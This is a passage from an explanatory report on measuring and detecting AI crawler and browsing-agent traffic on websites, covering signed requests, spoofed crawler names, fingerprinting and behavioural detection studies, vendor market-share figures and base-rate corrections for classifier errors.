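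Outages matter more for measurement. If an operator's directory goes offline, servers without a current copy can't attribute the operator's requests, so its verified traffic may appear to collapse even though its agents are sending as many requests as before. Meunier and Major recommend that servers record these requests as "unverified", separately from "invalid" requests, whose signatures fail the check.

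A valid signature shows only that someone holding a key listed at a certain address signed the request. It doesn't identify the company behind that address or show whether the client uses AI, since other clients, such as uptime monitors, can sign their requests too. The analyst still needs a directory of known bots to classify the request.

The protocol is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, and it is intended for the standards track. At a November 2025 meeting, three participants asked the group to define the problem and its use cases first (IETF, 2025). Another, Jonathan Hoyland, warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. The September draft addresses much of his concern by requiring the signature to cover the directory's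 address, so an impostor can't take a signed request and substitute another address.

Adoption is patchy as of late 2026. Cloudflare and HUMAN Security check signatures, and modules are available for the web servers Apache and Caddy. OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT Agent. According to Edge Network, a company that sells bot checks, Google signs the requests of its browsing agent but not those of Googlebot. Most requests on the web carry no signature. An unsigned request may come from a person, a crawler or an agent, and Meunier and Major warn against inferring anything from the missing signature.

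### Verified bots and signed agents

Cloudflare keeps the best-known directory of declared bots, and until mid-2026 it had two main classes. Verified bots, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, worked for the companies that ran them. Lee's *The age of agents* introduced the second class, signed agents, in August 2025. An end user directed a signed agent, and the platform it ran on signed its requests. The first members were ChatGPT Agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the remote-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

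The same software could fall into either class, depending on who directed it. Browser Rendering, a remote browser that Cloudflare sells, counted as a signed agent because any customer can direct it. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but counted as a verified bot, because Cloudflare alone directs it and gives it a separate signature. A customer could use Browser Rendering to run a fixed script with no AI, and the traffic would still have appeared under signed agents.

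On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged the two classes. Signed agents now count as verified, and the "direct" and "intermediary" labels described earlier mark the old distinction. Any series of verified-bot traffic that spans that date may therefore include agents after the merger that it excluded before.

To be verified by Cloudflare, a bot must identify itself by a signature, by reverse DNS or by published addresses with a stable user-agent string. It must also obey robots.txt and keep to reasonable request rates. If an organisation repeatedly breaks the policy, Cloudflare may withdraw verified status from all its bots at once. A count of verified traffic would then exclude that organisation's requests, even though they still came from the same addresses under the same names. Running the identity checks directly is therefore a better way to measure how much traffic declares itself truthfully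 than relying on the verified label.

### How many claims are false

HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) has the most detailed published figures on false claims of identity. The company examined its customers' traffic from 16 to 29 July 2025 and checked requests that claimed to come from 16 AI crawlers and fetchers against the operators' documentation. It found that 5.7% of these requests, or more than 2 million a day, were false. Most of the false requests used the name ChatGPT-User, which had about 10.1 million real requests a day and 2.0 million false ones.

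HUMAN Security suggests that impostors prefer to pose as fetchers because many sites allow fetchers. An experiment by the bot-defence company DataDome supports this. DataDome sent requests falsely labelled as coming from AI agents to roughly 700,000 of the world's most-visited websites, and most returned the page normally.

Nearly all the false ChatGPT-User requests came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI also uses for the real ones, so a check of the network name alone would have accepted them. Some seemed to come from addresses just outside OpenAI's ranges. HUMAN Security's example is 40.84.221.0, which sent over 14,000 requests. But all three addresses the company lists end in zero, as they would if someone had blanked the last number for privacy, so the true addresses may be elsewhere in the same blocks, possibly inside OpenAI's ranges.

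Other campaigns spread their requests across many addresses. One sent over 7,000 requests a day to a customer's blog about AI, using more than 10,000 addresses that averaged ten requests each. A limit on requests per address would have blocked few of them, but comparing the addresses with the published ranges exposes every request.

The other available figures range from about 1% to nearly 90%:

| Source | Name claimed | Share of requests that were false |
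| --- | --- | --- |
| HUMAN Security | All 16 crawlers and fetchers | 5.7% |
| HUMAN Security | ChatGPT-User | 16.5% |
| HUMAN Security | MistralAI-User | 2.6% |
| HUMAN Security | Perplexity-User | 1.1% |
| DataDome, February 2026 | PerplexityBot | 2.4% |
| Search Engine Journal | AI assistants | 81.8% (27 of 33) |
| Search Engine Journal | Googlebot | 86.6% (692 of 799) |

Forrester's percentages are so high mainly because his site was new and had few real visits. Scanners try every site they can find, and some of the supposed assistants in his log were looking for files containing passwords and other secrets. A site with thousands of genuine fetches a day could receive the same number of false ones, but they would be a small percentage of the total.

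The two bot-defence companies' figures differ more widely. HUMAN Security found that 16.5% of requests claiming to come from ChatGPT-User were false. DataDome's rate for ChatGPT-User must have been below 2.4%, because that was its highest rate for any AI agent, found for PerplexityBot. DataDome counted 7.9 million false ChatGPT-User requests in February 2026, about as many as HUMAN Security's daily number would produce in four days. The companies protect different websites, and the campaigns of July 2025 may have ended by February 2026.

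The rate also varies over time on a single network. In HUMAN Security's data, false ChatGPT-User requests held steady at about 2 million a day, while real ones varied with ChatGPT use between roughly 9 and 12 million, so the false share moved between about 18% and 14%. Subtracting a fixed 5.7% from every count would be wrong almost everywhere, and analysts have little reason to do it when they can check the addresses.

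Analysts should reclassify a request that fails the check rather than discard it. A client that falsely identifies itself as ChatGPT-User is nearly always a program, so its requests still count as automated traffic. Accepting the false label inflates the AI-driven share of traffic but not the total automated share.

### Agents on the user's own device

Published IP ranges work for programs that run in a company's data centre. The maker of an agentic browser such as Perplexity's Comet can't list its users' home and office IP addresses, because they belong to internet providers, change over time and also carry the household's ordinary browsing. A reverse DNS lookup would return the internet provider's name, not the browser maker's. Coding agents that run on a programmer's laptop have the same problem.

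In HUMAN Security's 2026 benchmark report, Comet, whose address cannot be used to verify its identity, made up 0.4% of AI-driven traffic in 2025. That was about two-thirds of the roughly 0.6% that the company attributed to all agents, and ChatGPT Agent made up the other 0.2%. The company says that it identifies operators by user-agent strings and infrastructure signals, and acknowledges that self-declared identity is unreliable.

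A signature could help because it doesn't depend on the IP address. Goose, one of the first signed agents, was designed to run on the user's machine. But a program that signs requests there needs access to a private key, and if the key is stored on the machine, a determined user might extract it and sign other traffic with it. The maker could instead keep the key on its own servers and sign each request remotely, but this would add some delay and show the maker which sites its users visit. Either way, the agent would have to stop signing when the user takes over, or the signature would label human browsing as the agent's.

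### Training, search or user action

After confirming who sent a request, the analyst still has to determine its purpose. Logs can't show this, because a page copied for training and a page copied for a search index leave identical lines. Analysts usually look up the bot's name in the operator's documentation and accept the stated purpose. Cloudflare (2025) sorts AI bots into training, search and user action (its term for visits by AI fetchers), and labels those with no clear purpose "undeclared". User action was the smallest of the three declared purposes at the start of 2025 but grew more than 21-fold by early December, closely tracking traffic from ChatGPT-User.

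Many crawlers have more than one purpose. Weiss and colleagues attribute over 36% of crawler requests in June 2026 to mixed-purpose crawlers and 52% to training crawlers, which leaves at most 12% for everything else. These proportions are not very stable. SEOmator reports that training accounted for 41.5% of AI-bot requests on Radar in November. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that Cloudflare has moved requests between the training and mixed classes after publication.

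Cloudflare now asks operators to declare every behaviour that applies to their bots. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, automatic checks test a new bot's address list, DNS records or signature before it enters the directory. These checks can establish that a bot belongs to its operator, but the operator's declaration is the only evidence of what happens to the pages the bot collects.

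The new scheme also makes AI traffic harder to measure. Cloudflare no longer sees a meaningful distinction between AI search and traditional search, and it classifies new crawlers of both kinds as "Search". A total built from these classes can't separate AI-driven traffic from ordinary search indexing, so the analyst has to go back to the names of individual bots.

### The Googlebot problem

Googlebot collects pages for Google's search results and for training its AI models in a single crawl. Website owners can use a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended to refuse the use of their pages for Gemini, Google's AI model. Googlebot visits in the same way regardless of this entry, so the log doesn't show how Google uses a page. No Google crawler uses the name Google-Extended, so Forrester could dismiss four requests under that name without looking up their IP addresses.

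Counting Googlebot as an AI bot about doubles the AI share. Cloudflare found that Googlebot made 4.5% of HTML requests on its network in 2025, and that other AI bots made 4.2%. According to PPC Land, people made 43.5% of the requests and non-AI bots made 47.9%. Including Googlebot therefore raises the AI share from 4.2% to 8.7% of all HTML requests, and from 7.4% to 15.4% of automated ones.

Counting Googlebot as AI traffic also affects the trend, probably moving the peak from June to April. Googlebot's share rose from just under 2.5% at the start of the year to 11% in late April, then fell back and ended at 5%. The other AI bots' share was lowest in early April, at 2.4%, and peaked at 6.4% in late June.

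Microsoft's Bingbot has the same dual purpose. It made 6% of verified-bot requests in 2025, compared with over 28% for Googlebot. If HTML pages made up a similar proportion of each bot's requests, Bingbot made about 1% of all HTML requests. If Cloudflare counted Bingbot among the non-AI bots, adding that 1% to the AI share would bring it close to 10%.

One copy of a page fetched by Googlebot can serve both search and AI, so assigning a fixed share of its requests to AI, such as half, would be arbitrary. Cloudflare treats the crawler differently in its statistics and its blocking rules. Its 2025 statistics kept Googlebot separate from the AI bots, but under its blocking defaults of September 2026, a rule against training also applies to crawlers that combine training with search, as Cloudflare's *Changelog* explains. The clearest way to publish the figure is to list dual-purpose crawlers separately,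 so that readers can include or exclude them.

Counting Googlebot as AI traffic doesn't change agents' share of all traffic, because Googlebot isn't a browsing agent, but it lowers their share of AI-driven traffic by enlarging the denominator. HUMAN Security put the latter share at 1.7% for December 2025. That figure evidently excludes Googlebot, since Google has only a small part in the company's list of AI bots. Adding Googlebot in the proportion Cloudflare observed would reduce the figure to about 0.8%.

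### A lower bound

Let V be the AI requests that declare themselves and pass a check, F the false claims, and U the AI requests that don't declare themselves or can't prove their identity. A count by name gives V + F, while the true number is V + U. The count by name is therefore too high whenever F is larger than U, and names alone aren't enough to tell whether it is. In HUMAN Security's two weeks, a count by name would have put declared ChatGPT-User traffic 20% above the verified figure. V alone is a lower bound on the true number, apart from errors caused by the occasional stolen key, copied signature or outdated address list.

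The lower bound excludes requests that can't be verified, but publishing their number beside it shows how uncertain the count is. On Forrester's site, 36 requests used the name of Perplexity's crawler and 12 passed verification, so between 12 and 36 of them were genuine.

The bound should be fairly close to the true figure for the training crawlers of large AI companies, which mostly name themselves and publish their addresses. It is likely to be far too low for browsing agents, many of which don't name themselves. For example, assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise at log-in and sign-up appear there as ordinary traffic. The bound can also rise when an existing agent starts to sign its requests, even if its activity stays the same. Laxman reports that the number of new bots submitted to Cloudflare each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, so some of the growth in declared traffic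 may come from better labelling.

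## Detecting agents that look like ordinary browsers

When a browsing agent does not sign its requests and sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string, a site owner has to recognise it by indirect evidence. The agent's browser still opens a connection, sends headers, runs the page's scripts and reports clicks and keystrokes, and any of these can differ from those of a person's browser.

### A short history of robot detection

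For most of the web's first two decades, researchers looked for robots in server logs. Cooperative robots requested robots.txt, a convention that Martijn Koster proposed in 1994, and hardly any human visitors did. Researchers could spot other robots because they requested pages but no images, arrived without a referring page, or kept the same pace all night. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) cites work of this kind, from Kabe and Miyazaki, who tried to identify clients from access logs in 2000, to a 2011 survey by Doran and Gokhale.

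These methods relied on robots not loading pages the way browsers do. Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright removed that difference by letting a script operate a real browser, which fetches images and runs the page's scripts. Websites then began using scripts in the page to detect automation. These scripts can read dozens of browser properties, and the combination, called a fingerprint, may match a known automation tool or contain contradictions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that about 32% of the popular websites that blocked crawlers used browser fingerprints. By 2021 Iliou and colleagues were combining server logs with mouse movements.

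A conventional script repeats fixed steps and tends to fail when a page changes, but a browsing agent's path through a site can vary as much as a person's. Detectors therefore combine several kinds of evidence.

### The connection and the encryption handshake

The server learns the client's network address first, and public databases show whose network it belongs to. Conventional bots mostly run on rented servers, so an address in a data centre is suspicious. This check works for some agents. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, all of ChatGPT Agent's visits came through Cloudflare's network, and an address database classed 88% of them as coming from hosting infrastructure. But an agent on the user's own computer has the user's address. The cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, each connected through more than 30 networks, nearly always from addresses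 that looked like those of American homes.

The next check uses the handshake that sets up encryption. The client's opening message, the Client Hello, lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. A tool called JA4 condenses this list into a short code, and clients that share the same networking software usually share a code. The download tool curl has a different list from Chrome's, even when its user-agent string identifies it as Chrome. Browsing agents usually pass this check because they control a real Chrome browser. Most of the agents on the researchers' own computers had the same main codes as Chrome operated by a person. ChatGPT Agent was an exception, offering 28 encryption methods but only 12 optional features, and no other tool in the study shared its code.

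*Whose Agent Are You?* reports that four agents list the encryption method ChaCha20 first, while Browser Use and Skyvern list AES first. Chrome chooses the order based on whether the computer's processor can speed up AES, so a person and an agent using the same kind of machine would produce the same order.

### HTTP headers

Modern browsers identify themselves in several headers, so a detector can check whether the headers agree. Chrome sends its name and version in both the user-agent string and the Sec-Ch-Ua header. The Sec-Fetch headers indicate why the browser is making the request, for example to open a page or to load an image within one. A simple script that copies Chrome's user-agent string often omits the other headers. An agent's browser sends them all, but the software that controls the browser can make them inconsistent.

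*Whose Agent Are You?* found such inconsistencies in several agents. In 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, the Sec-Ch-Ua header identified the browser as HeadlessChrome, a version of Chrome with no visible window, while the user-agent string typically identified it as Microsoft's Edge. Requests from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents always identified the browser as HeadlessChrome and never included a preferred language, which people's browsers normally send. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the Sec-Fetch headers broke the paper's rules, for instance by describing an image request as unconnected to any page. However, one of those rules is too strict because it requires a "user" marker whenever a page opens, and browsers omit that marker when a script rather than a click opens the page.

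The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents also had nearly identical handshakes and headers, which the paper takes as a sign of shared infrastructure. A simpler explanation may be that the Claude and Gemini agents ran in the same browser, since both were computer-use models, for which the developer generally supplies the browser.

### Browser properties

A script on the page can read the screen size, installed fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and many other properties. The automation tools Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer normally set `navigator.webdriver`, which marks the browser as automated. Agents that run in a company's data centre often have unusual but constant values for these properties. Wang and colleagues and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* independently found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, a number few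 home computers have. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, reported no installed fonts.

Agents on the user's computer are much harder to distinguish this way. On the same Mac, OpenAI's browser Atlas, Browser Use and Anthropic's extension Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints, because the script recorded properties of the Mac. Skyvern stood out because it replaced some of these values. It reported New York time while the others reported Los Angeles time. Some agents also have modes meant to make them less conspicuous, but *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* found that these often made them more conspicuous, because the altered values contradicted others.

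### Behaviour on the page

A person moving a mouse produces a continuous stream of position reports along a curved path. The agents that Wang and colleagues recorded produced a single report at the click location, as if the pointer had jumped there. *Whose Agent Are You?* measured mouse paths of more than 150 pixels for some agents, but it added up the distances between reported positions, so a few jumps would give the same total.

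Agents and people enter text at different speeds and by different methods. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields, and ChatGPT Agent used the Windows paste shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac. Claude for Chrome usually filled a field in one step without pressing any keys. Skyvern held each key for about 11 milliseconds and waited about 10 milliseconds before pressing the next. That is nearly 50 characters a second, roughly six times the speed of a person who types 100 words a minute. The students in the study typed more slowly and much less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

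Agents scroll in jumps. Some go straight to the element they need, which suggests they read the page's underlying structure, while others move down in steps and examine a screenshot at each one. Scroll distance alone does not reliably distinguish agents from people, since ChatGPT Agent scrolled further on average than the students did.

Pauses between actions may be the most characteristic sign of an AI model. At each step, the agent captures the page, sends it to the model and waits for a decision before acting. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, ChatGPT's requests came in short bursts separated by long gaps, and 7 of its 30 runs took around 700 seconds. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the most useful features for telling models apart were how much the gaps between actions varied, the average gap around clicks and the time before the first action. A conventional script has no model to wait for,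 so its gaps tend to be short or regular. But people also pause to read or think, and request timing alone identified human visitors poorly in *Whose Agent Are You?*.

### Four laboratory studies from 2026

Each of the four papers reports training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to assign new ones to a class. The main classifiers combine many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the average keystroke lasts more than 60 milliseconds. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones, while random forests and Extra Trees build theirs independently.

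Most of the results are F1 scores. Suppose a test contains 100 Comet sessions, and the classifier labels 120 sessions as Comet, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.82

The macro F1 is the average of this score over all classes.

| Study | What it classified | Sessions | Classifier | Main result | Unseen agents |
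| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents and people | 7,000 agent, 546 human | XGBoost | F1 of 1.00 | Not tested |
| *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* | 6 agents, automation tools and people | 1,383 in all, about 40 human | Random forest | 99.3% accuracy | Not tested |
| *Whose Agent Are You?* | 6 agents, 3 crawlers and people | 180 agent, 90 crawler, 30 human | Extra Trees | 100% accuracy, crawlers excluded | Not tested |
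| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 AI models | 14,700 agent, no human | XGBoost | Macro F1 of 0.73 to 0.79 | Mostly somewhat better than chance |

#### FP-Agent

Wang and colleagues tested Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern on the flight, shopping and forum pages described earlier. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers trained an XGBoost classifier on four-fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.82 with 418 browser features, 0.999 with 50 behavioural features, and 1.00 with both sets.

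To see how well the classifier would carry over to other activities, Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser features included, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, but the set-up may have raised these scores. The agents that ran locally used the researchers' few test machines, so the classifier could distinguish them from the students by recognising the machines. Wang and colleagues warn that agents and people may share fingerprints in practice.

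The classifier also has to choose among the seven agents and "human", so it must mislabel any other agent. Labeling a new agent as Comet would matter little for measuring agents' share of traffic, but labeling it as human would matter a great deal. The study did not test which would happen.

#### On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot

This study covered ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use, Skyvern, the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Crawl4AI, which it describes as closer to a scripted crawler. The researchers also made visits with conventional automation tools and by hand. They used only the address, the handshake, and the browser's properties and headers as features, and left out behaviour. A random forest was right 59.6% of the time with the address alone, 45.4% with the handshake alone, 80.6% with those two together, and 93.1% with the browser layer alone. With all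 the layers, it was right 99.3% of the time, averaged over ten random divisions of the data.

The researchers and the local agents used the same two computers, so the classifier could not separate them by recognising the machine, as FP-Agent's classifier could. But the human sample was very small. Each test used a fifth of the data, including about eight human visits, and a detector that mislabels one human visit in 50 would get all eight right about 85% of the time.

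Under the same classification method, the unsolicited visits mentioned earlier, which cover about 93 days between January and May 2026, did not clearly match any of the agents studied.

This result suggests that a public website nobody has a reason to visit still attracts crawlers and scanners, but few or no browsing agents, so a site owner shouldn't assume that unexplained automated visits come from agents. It is also a rough check on false alarms, and the only one in the four papers that used traffic the researchers had not generated themselves. The check is fairly easy to pass, because most of the visitors ran no scripts, which made them look quite unlike a browsing agent.

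The absence is weak evidence of how common agents are on the web, because nobody had a reason to send one to these sites. The researchers had chosen a random domain name to keep people away, so estimating the human share of web activity from the same records would give a figure near zero. An agent outside the six could also have visited without producing a clear match.

#### Whose Agent Are You?

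*Whose Agent Are You?* tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with 30 runs each. It compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers, also with 30 runs each. The study used 9 features of request timing, 36 of the handshake, 35 of the headers and 108 of behaviour. In each of 30 rounds, an Extra Trees classifier was trained on all but one run per class and tested on the runs left out. Accuracy was 85.7% with timing, 76.7% with the handshake, 82.0% with headers and 100% with behaviour, whether alone or combined with the other features.

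The perfect score covers 210 sessions from agents and people. The crawlers ran no scripts and produced no behavioural data, so the researchers left them out of that comparison. Some of the behavioural features depend on the test site. One group records which of the site's pages a visitor opened, and four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer passed over a panel. A classifier can separate the agents perfectly using such details, which don't exist on other websites.

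All 30 people used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so a classifier could identify human visitors by recognising that laptop's handshake. When the researchers removed features that might reveal the source, the F1 score for identifying humans from the handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84. After a visitor's first three requests, the combined features gave a macro F1 just above 0.60, well below the final score. The researchers did not test new agents or later versions of the same ones.

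#### Known By Their Actions

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify which AI model was choosing the steps in sessions already known to come from agents. They ran 14 models in the same harness, the program that sends the model screenshots and carries out its decisions. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded its actions and their timing. An XGBoost classifier identified the model from these records with a macro F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

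This is the only one of the four studies that tested unfamiliar visitors. The researchers left each model out of the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier recognized that model's sessions as unfamiliar. Their measure was the probability that the classifier rated a random unfamiliar session as less familiar than a random familiar one, which would be 0.5 by chance. It was above 0.6 for most models but ranged from 0.38 to 0.84.

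Changing the harness or website had a larger effect. A classifier trained on one harness scored between 0.10 and 0.21 on six models in another, where guessing would give 0.17. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon gave 0.30, and the reverse gave 0.26. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, so the method can work when examples from each harness are available. The study suggests that behavioural fingerprints don't carry over well to new software or websites. It included no people, so it can't show how well behaviour separates them from agents.

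### From evidence to a score

Commercial systems reduce the evidence about a request to a label or a number, which the website uses to decide how to treat it. Wang and colleagues describe these products as combinations of rules, known patterns, challenges, machine learning and traps for bots. A rule can settle an obvious case, such as a browser that identifies itself as automated. In less obvious cases, a trained model weighs the signals together.

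An invented example shows how the weighing can work. Suppose the system starts with even odds that a visitor is human, and that a home address, a normal handshake and ordinary browser properties each double the odds. The odds are then 8 to 1, a probability of 89%, and the visitor might score 89 on a scale from 1 to 99. If the pointer then jumps to every target and all the text is pasted, and this combination is 40 times as common among agents as among people, the odds fall to 8 to 40. That is a probability of 17%, and the score might be 17.

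Cloudflare's score has the same range, and a threshold of 30 separates "likely automated" from "likely human". The visitor in the example would cross that threshold only after the behavioural evidence arrived. But Cloudflare scores individual requests, and when a browser first requests a page, the visitor has not yet moved a mouse or typed anything on it. The system has only the connection, the headers and whatever it knows from earlier requests. An agent on the user's computer also looks most like the user in this evidence.

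The cutoff of 30 is a practical choice, and moving it would change the measured share of bots even if traffic stayed the same. The score also doesn't show whether a bot uses AI. A price scraper and a browsing agent can both score 10, so counting agents requires a separate classification. *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026) likewise describes undeclared agent sessions that go undetected by tools with only two categories, bot and human.

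Two of the laboratory studies tested Cloudflare's free protection. Wang and colleagues found that it fully blocked only Manus, while the other six agents finished their tasks, and they concluded that it had detected one agent in seven. But the number blocked may understate the number detected, because Cloudflare had listed ChatGPT Agent as a signed agent since 2025 and so could recognise some of the traffic it let through. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, the free protection even let through curl requests that were openly identified as curl, apparently because they came from a university rather than a data centre. Neither result shows what score Cloudflare's paid product would have given these visitors.

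### Which agents HUMAN Security recognises

HUMAN Security publishes a monthly breakdown of the agents it recognises on its customers' websites. It identifies them by behaviour, user-agent strings and, where available, direct integration. For April 2026, HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) attributed roughly 71% of the activity of the top ten agents to browser-based agents, led by Comet and Atlas. That figure is too low to include Claude for Chrome, which is an extension but also works inside the user's browser. Adding it raises the total considerably:

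| 2026 | Comet | Atlas | Claude for Chrome | These three together | ChatGPT Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 48.1% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 86.8% | 8.6% |
| May | 47.0% | 20.3% | 18.6% | 85.9% | almost 9% |
| June | 47.6% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| July | 47.1% | 15.5% | 24.0% | 86.6% | 6.1% |
| August | 40.7% | 4.1% | 22.0% | 66.8% | 19.8% |

From April to July, about 85% of recognised agent traffic came from browsers or extensions on users' own devices. These agents are the hardest to identify from their addresses and handshakes. The true share may have been higher, since detectors are more likely to miss an agent on a home computer than one in a data centre.

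The mix of agents can change quickly. HUMAN Security attributed 82.5% of agent traffic to ChatGPT Agent in August 2025 but only 42% a month later, when Comet had 52.5%. OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August 2026. That same month, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can also operate a browser, entered HUMAN Security's list with 7.3%.

The largest change came in the autumn. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse made 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security recorded in October, while Comet made only 3.6%. Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 89%, leaving at most 11% for Comet and Claude for Chrome combined, down from 62.7% in August. Southern (2026) stresses in the title, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, that these figures come from one company. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from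 Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome also noticed Muse in the third quarter.

Total agent traffic would have had to grow elevenfold between August and October for Comet to make the same number of requests with its smaller share. More likely, Comet lost users, or something changed in how HUMAN Security recognises agents. An agent enters the breakdown only when the company can identify it, which may be some time after it starts visiting websites. The breakdown covers only recognised agents, so it doesn't show how many the company misses.

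### From the laboratory to live websites

The laboratory studies used a mix of visitors that no real website has. In Wang and colleagues' data, agents made up 93% of sessions. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reports results from a commercial detection service on hundreds of domains, which classed 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days as agents acting for a person and 44% as other bots. Excluding those other bots, agents made up about 0.35% of visitors. Packer's company sells agent detection and would presumably benefit from a larger number, which makes the low figure more credible. The figure still depends on which agents the detector can recognise. When agents are this rare, mistaking even a small share of human visitors for agents could produce more false detections than there are real agents.

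Real human visitors are also more varied than the ones in the studies. Two of the three studies with human visitors recorded them only on the researchers' own computers, and the third recruited undergraduates. Many people produce some of the signals that the studies associate with agents. When someone taps a link on a phone, the browser typically reports one pointer movement followed by a click at the same place, as it does for an agent. Password managers fill in fields without keystrokes, and people who navigate by keyboard may never move the pointer. A detector can usually recognize phones from the browser's properties and allow for them, but it has to learn from examples of all these visitors.

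Agents change faster than researchers can publish studies of them. None of the four papers tested Muse, which made at least 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security recorded in October. Atlas, one of the seven agents in FP-Agent, no longer exists as a separate browser. Agents with the same name also behaved differently across studies. In FP-Agent, ChatGPT's agent pasted its text and Skyvern finished its entries with individual keystrokes. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, ChatGPT's agent typed each character and Skyvern used almost no individual keystrokes. The researchers may have used different versions or settings, but a detector on a live site would have to handle those differences too. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports noticeable changes in several tools during its four-month study.

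A detector therefore needs regular retraining, with new examples from each agent on the kinds of website where the detector will be used. Retraining is fast, since Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a classifier for all 14 models in about three seconds. Collecting reliable labels takes more work, because someone has to run every new agent and version and record what it does.

### Sessions that a person and an agent share

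In all four studies, either an agent or a person controlled the whole session. In an agentic browser, control can pass between the two several times in a session, while the handshake, IP address, cookies and most browser properties stay the same. According to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*, a price-comparison agent that opens a product page 40 times in an hour looks the same in standard analytics as 40 human visits.

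When control of a session passes between a person and an agent, behaviour is the signal most likely to change. A detector that averages the whole session can miss the change, because a long stretch of human scrolling and typing outweighs a few pointer jumps by the agent. If the detector instead classified short windows of the session, the analyst could report the agent's share of page views or time without labelling the whole session as human or agent.

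Short windows contain less evidence, however. In FP-Agent, accuracy stopped improving after about three minutes when the classifier used behaviour alone, and after about one minute when it also used browser features. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the macro F1 for identifying a model averaged 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Distinguishing an agent from a person should be easier than distinguishing 14 models, but none of these studies measured it within a session shared by both. In the earlier example, an agent compared hotels for two minutes of a 20-minute visit, which is too short for the FP-Agent classifier to reach its full accuracy from behaviour alone.

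The detector's windows also have uncertain start and end times. After the last pointer jump, the person may spend half a minute reading what the agent found, and the page receives no events that show who is in control. To test the windows' accuracy, researchers would need a browser that records the exact moment of each handover.

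## Correcting a count for classification errors

A detector misses some agent sessions and flags some sessions that are not from agents. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the proportion of agent sessions that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of other sessions that it leaves unflagged. An analyst who knows both rates can correct the count. When agents are rare, the corrected count depends mostly on the specificity.

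### False alarms when agents are rare

Suppose browsing agents account for 500 of a website's 100,000 sessions, or 0.5%. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 450 of those 500 sessions. It also flags 1% of the other 99,500, which is 995. The site would report 1,445 agent sessions, or 1.45% of the total, nearly three times the true share. Only 31% of the flagged sessions come from agents.

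Medicine has the same problem with rare diseases. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the example of a test that is 95% accurate for a disease that 1% of people have. Only 16% of those who test positive are ill. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the same argument to detecting computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred.

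Laboratory tests can hide the problem when agents are overrepresented in the test data. Agents made up 93% of the sessions in Wang and colleagues' data, and with that mix, about 99.9% of the sessions flagged by the detector in the example would be agents. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead when the test data contain too many examples of the rare class.

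False alarms raise the count and missed agents lower it. At the rates above, the two errors cancel out when agents make up 9.1% of sessions, and the detector undercounts when the share is higher. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer, a tool that scores how likely a Twitter account is to be a bot. They simulated a population with 15% bots and used a cutoff from an earlier study. Humans made up 41% of the flagged accounts, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. Those figures imply that it flagged about 5% of all accounts, a third of the true share of bots.

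### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The observed share is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

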